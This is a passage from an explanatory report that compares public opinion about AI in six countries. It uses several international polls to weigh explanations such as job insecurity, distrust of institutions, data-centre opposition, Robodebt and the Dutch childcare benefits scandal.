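People in some of the six countries may simply be undecided. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes the pollster Mandate's survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. When asked about AI's merits, 41% of Germans gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, as did 43% to 45% of people in Poland, France, Italy and Hungary.

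People in the unimpressed countries also see dangers in AI. In the Melbourne survey, large majorities of the Dutch and Germans were concerned about its risks, so the two groups of countries differ mainly in how people feel about AI in daily life.

The two groups also share a doubt about AI's effect on the environment. On average, 49% of people in the 2026 AI Monitor thought AI's potential benefits outweighed its environmental costs, and 39% disagreed. Ipsos found that people in English-speaking countries and Western Europe were more likely to disagree.

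A country's average is a poor guide to what any one resident thinks. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, including all of the six except Belgium. Differences between countries made up only 5% to 7% of the variation in how worried people were about AI taking jobs and how comfortable they were with driverless cars and robotic surgery.

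If 6% of the variation lies between countries, national averages can still differ widely. In the average country, about 60% of people were worried about jobs, and the usual formula implies that about two-thirds of countries would fall between roughly 49% and 70%. The gap between the worried and unimpressed groups can therefore be real even though both contain many enthusiasts and sceptics.

### Why would English-speaking countries be more worried?

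The English word "nervous" may exaggerate the difference, but other questions divide the countries similarly. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports an August 2025 survey in four English-speaking countries and five others.

| Answer | Australia, Britain, Canada, United States | Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain |
|---|---|---|
| AI's drawbacks will outweigh its benefits | 31–36% | 14–27% |
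| Worried about AI's impact on my future career | 33–36% | 21–28% |
| The same, among people aged 18 to 29 | 40–49% | 23–38% |

In Mandate's survey, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe.

The pattern has exceptions. Pew Research Center (2025) found Italians, Brazilians and Greeks about as concerned as Americans and Australians. In the poll by the British research firm Public First, which GZERO Media reported, the French were more negative than the British.

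Similar labour markets could be part of the reason. Employers in English-speaking countries can generally dismiss people more easily than those in Germany, Belgium or the Netherlands. YouGov found no clear divide in worry about current jobs, but English speakers were more worried about their future careers, by about 10 points. That is roughly half the gap in nervousness between the two groups in the AI Monitor. The two polls covered different countries, so the comparison is rough, but career worries probably can't explain the whole gap.

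Shared English-language news and entertainment might also spread anxiety. Many people in India and Singapore read the news in English, and both publics were more nervous about AI than average in the 2025 AI Monitor. But they were also very positive about its benefits, so English-language media can't be enough to make a public gloomy. Quebec is a better test because most people there speak French. If English-language media matter, Quebecers should be calmer than other Canadians and perhaps closer to the French or Belgians.

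American politics could have influenced views of AI in other English-speaking countries. According to Social Europe, as many as 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain see AI as harmful, while most similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain give positive or neutral answers. The British left may have picked up American arguments or reached the same conclusion independently.

Germans and the Dutch have about as little faith in American regulation of AI as Canadians and Australians do, so distrust of the United States doesn't distinguish the two groups.

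Social Europe offers several other reasons why continental Europe is calm about AI. Europe isn't leading the race to build the most advanced AI, it has seen less local opposition to data centres, and it hasn't yet had a wave of job losses attributed to AI. The article doesn't test any of these, and the first doesn't fit Canada or Australia, which aren't leading the race either.

Timing is a problem for most of these explanations. The two groups were already 12 points apart on nervousness in late 2021, before ChatGPT and before most people had heard of AI data centres. The gap widened after ChatGPT, and again between 2025 and 2026. In that last year the English-speaking average barely changed (65% to 66%), while the average of the other three fell from 49% to 45%. Explaining the latest widening therefore partly means explaining why Germans, Belgians and the Dutch became less nervous.

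### The United States

Clifford Young and Bernard Mendez of Ipsos blame American pessimism about AI on distrust and a sense of unfairness. In *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, they argue that AI has "weak social pillars" in the United States because it feeds a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". In *What Americans agree on about AI*, they add that a "fierce populist streak" could unite Americans of both parties on the subject.

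Many Americans hold this belief. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports a poll in which 64% said things in the country were "rigged for the elite" and 55% wanted to limit technology companies' profits from AI and make them pay for the jobs it eliminates. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat. It found that 79% worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries.

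Americans also expect most of the gains to go to someone else. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) describes an Ipsos poll of a random sample of 1,533 people in or close to the workforce, conducted for the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group. Only 6% expected workers to be the main beneficiaries of AI. In the survey Ipsos ran for Google, though, about half of Americans thought workers were likely to benefit.

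These polls show that Americans distrust the economy and dislike AI, but not that one causes the other. A simple first test would be to compare people who think the economy is rigged with people of the same age, income and party who don't. If both groups were equally negative about AI, that would be evidence against a causal link.

In The National Memo's *Why Do Americans Fear The Advent Of AI*, Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, suggests that Americans fear AI because their safety net is weak, they don't trust the government to set limits, AI companies spend heavily on politics, and many households are already struggling with prices. He also blames the Trump administration's closeness to technology executives.

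Bernstein supports the point about trust with survey figures, and cites research showing that people take more business risks when they expect social policy to protect them if they fail. The same plausibly applies to new technology. But Canadians and Australians have public health insurance and trust their own country's regulation of AI more than Americans do, and they are at least as nervous as Americans. The main rise in American nervousness can't be due to the Trump administration either, because it happened between 2021 and 2023, under Biden.

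Data centres are a newer grievance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 49% of Americans opposed building new ones in their area, 21% supported it and 30% were neutral. *Public Anxiety Surges as AI Integration Outpaces Trust, New Poll Finds* puts opposition at 65% and reports worries about electricity prices, water and noise. In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, two to three times the share in the European countries.

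Such worries came too late to cause the rise in nervousness by 2023, but they may have helped worsen American opinion in 2026. In the Annenberg survey, only 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) lists electricity bills among the reasons for the backlash, along with jobs, the environment and the enrichment of the wealthy. It also cites a Gallup survey in which only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI.

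Americans are more pessimistic about AI in some areas than in others. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 19% for the economy. Bautista and colleagues found Americans more worried than average about AI taking jobs (68%), but close to average in their comfort with robotic surgery.

Some people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. Annenberg found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive.

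### Canada

Canada's public is among the least enthusiastic in every survey, which is surprising because Canadian researchers did so much to develop AI. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal helped invent the methods behind today's systems, and in 2017 Canada became the first country to adopt a national AI strategy.

One possible reason is that Hinton and Bengio are now among the best-known people warning about AI. Both began speaking out more forcefully in the spring of 2023. Canadian nervousness did rise between the 2022 and 2023 polls, but no faster than in the Netherlands and more slowly than in Australia, so any effect of the warnings wasn't particular to Canada.

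Canadians may also expect other countries to profit from Canadian research, since most of the largest AI companies are American. In the 2026 AI Monitor, Canadians were less likely than Americans, and slightly less likely than Britons (18%), to think AI would help their country's economy. This fits the idea, but asking Canadians which countries they expect to gain would test it more directly.

Hampson and colleagues suggest that people in advanced economies associate AI with job losses, bias and disinformation, while people in emerging economies see it as a way to get better healthcare and financial services. They didn't test whether these associations cause the difference in trust. In their survey, 51% of North Americans thought AI would compromise their privacy, compared with 46% of Europeans and almost 40% of people worldwide.

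General worry about privacy is a weaker explanation. In the same survey, 84% of people were concerned about their online privacy, and nearly everyone in India, Kenya and South Africa was worried about how companies and others handle their data. Yet Indians and South Africans are among the most positive publics on AI.

Tension with the United States might also have made Canadians less enthusiastic. They became less excited about AI products between the 2024 and 2025 polls, and Ipsos did the 2025 interviews during a trade dispute in which President Trump talked of making Canada the 51st state. Canadians were boycotting American goods, and some may have extended their anger to American technology. But British excitement fell by 8 points a year later without a comparable dispute, so the timing of the Canadian fall may be a coincidence.

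### Australia

Australians have direct experience of a harmful automated system. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, that wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people they had to repay welfare benefits.

The system took people's annual income from tax records and wrongly assumed they had earned it evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, seemed to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system treated them as if they had hidden their earnings while claiming benefits, and demanded money back. The system used no machine learning, but people could reasonably take it as a warning about letting computers make decisions.

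The polls don't show that Robodebt made Australians unusually worried about AI. The government conceded in 2019 that it had raised debts unlawfully. Two years later, in the first AI Monitor, Australians were about as nervous about AI products as Americans and Canadians.

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, then heard evidence in late 2022 and early 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 polls, nervousness rose more in Australia than in any of the other five countries. It is not clear that the inquiry caused this, because ChatGPT came out during the same period and nervousness rose even more in France and Italy. The commission published its report in July 2023, after that year's poll. By 2024 the Australian benefits score had risen by 4 points, so there is no sign that the report damaged opinion of AI products.

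In the Melbourne survey, Australians were less positive about the balance of AI's benefits and risks in late 2024 than in late 2022, but Canadian opinion worsened slightly more.

None of these questions covers government decisions made by computer, so Robodebt might still have made Australians warier of those. The consultancy EY (2026) found that people in Australia and New Zealand were more concerned about losing control to AI than people in other markets. New Zealand didn't have Robodebt, so the scheme may not explain this concern.

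Worry about jobs may be a more ordinary reason for Australians' pessimism. In YouGov's survey, 66% of Australians expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, tied with Britain for the highest share among the nine countries. But this worry wouldn't explain why Australia came last of 47 publics on benefits and risks in the Melbourne survey, since Canadians and Americans were more pessimistic about jobs in the survey Ipsos ran for Google.

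### The Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did more political damage than Robodebt, and it involved software that learns from data. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they repay years of benefits. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. One factor in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

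The Dutch were the least nervous of the six publics in the first AI Monitor, which Ipsos carried out about ten months after the resignation. If the scandal had made them afraid of AI, that poll should have shown it. They have also continued to trust their country to regulate AI.

The scandal could instead have lowered Dutch expectations of AI, since only 33% saw more benefits than drawbacks in that first poll. The AI Monitor has no earlier Dutch figure, so it can't show a fall. Belgium is a rough comparison because it is a neighbour with similar income and had no scandal on this scale. Belgians scored slightly higher, but the gap was within the margin of error. In the Melbourne survey three years later, the two publics were within 3 points on both trust and benefits.

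People may also have drawn other lessons from the scandal. The software selected families for checks, but officials made the accusations, and strict rules let them demand full repayment for small mistakes. A Dutch person could blame the tax authority, the politicians who wrote the rules or racial discrimination without objecting to chatbots. In the Melbourne survey, the Dutch were the most accepting of AI of the six publics.

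Researchers could measure any remaining effect of the scandal by reminding a random half of Dutch respondents of it before asking about AI. Separate questions about AI in government and AI in shops or phones would also show whether distrust spreads from one to the other. For now, low expectations are a better supported explanation than the scandal, because few Dutch workers think AI will replace them, and the Dutch benefits score has stayed low while nervousness has remained near or below the world average.

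### Germany

In the 2025 AI Monitor, Germans and Belgians were the most likely of the six publics to trust AI-using companies with their personal data. This doesn't fit well with the common view that German caution about technology comes from strong feelings about data protection, which many trace to surveillance under the Nazis and in communist East Germany.

YouGov's results are even harder to reconcile with the idea that concern about data makes Germans unusually suspicious of AI. YouGov asked about AI's impact so far on different areas of life and subtracted negative answers from positive ones. Germany scored +39 on fighting crime, while the other eight countries scored between +2 and +14. Police use of AI often involves surveillance, so we would expect people who are especially protective of their data to be less positive about it. Germans were also far more positive about transportation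 (+43, compared with +8 to +26 elsewhere). The German translation might partly explain differences this large, but the results don't suggest unusual suspicion.

Low benefits at work better explain Germany's usual score. Fewer Germans than Americans say AI has saved them time, and relatively few expect it to make them more efficient in the future. But this doesn't explain why the benefits score rose so much up to 2025, as Stanford HAI noted, and then lost the whole gain in one year.

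Growing fear probably didn't cause the fall in Germany, because nervousness there also went down, from 46% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. Worry might explain the fall in Canada, where the benefits score dropped by 6 points while nervousness rose by 3.

The general state of the German economy isn't a good explanation either. The economy shrank in both 2023 and 2024, but Germans became more positive about AI over those years. Anyone proposing an economic explanation would have to show why a weak economy mattered in 2026 and not before.

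Disappointment is a more plausible explanation. Germans may have expected a lot from AI in 2025 and then found that it changed little in their own lives. Ipsos's British office suggests the same explanation for Britain, where the benefits score fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Only 35% of people there say AI has profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, compared with an average of 54% across all 32 countries. The explanation hasn't been properly tested in either country. The best test would be to interview the same people twice and see whether those who had gained least from AI changed their minds most.

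Part of the fall may also come from how people answered. In the same year, agreement in Germany that AI has more benefits than drawbacks fell by 12 points, and agreement that it makes people nervous fell by 5. Both could fall if Ipsos reached people who were less inclined to agree with statements in general, or if more respondents chose neutral answers. But even if this explained the whole drop in nervousness and lowered the benefits score by the same amount, 7 points of the fall in the benefits score would remain.

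Germany was one of 17 countries where the benefits score fell, out of the 28 that Ipsos polled in both years. Many Germans also seem not to have a firm opinion, since 41% gave Mandate a neutral answer or none. People like that can change their answers without changing their minds much, which might make the German score more volatile than others.

### Belgium

Belgium has changed the least of the six. Its benefits score has barely moved in five AI Monitors, and nervousness has changed little since the general jump in 2023. An explanation for Belgium therefore has to account for a score that has always been fairly low rather than for a turning point.

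A steady national figure for Belgium could still hide different trends in Dutch-speaking Flanders and French-speaking Wallonia. The two regions have separate newspapers and broadcasters, and their residents can disagree sharply on other subjects. In an Ipsos poll, 34% of people in Flanders had a positive view of education, compared with 16% in Wallonia.

The AI Monitor's Belgian sample is too small to show much about differences between Flanders and Wallonia. If Ipsos interviews 500 Belgians in proportion to population, about 290 live in Flanders and 160 in Wallonia. A difference between the regions would have to exceed about 10 points before we could distinguish it from chance. A gap as large as the one on education would probably show up, but a 3-point gap, like the one between the Dutch and Belgian benefits scores, would not.

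Comparing Belgium's regions could also help explain differences between countries. Flemings share a language with the Dutch, and Walloons share one with the French, but Flemings and Walloons live under the same national government and much of the same labour law. If Flemings answered like the Dutch and Walloons like the French, that would suggest language and media as a cause. If Flemings and Walloons answered alike, national institutions would be a more likely explanation.
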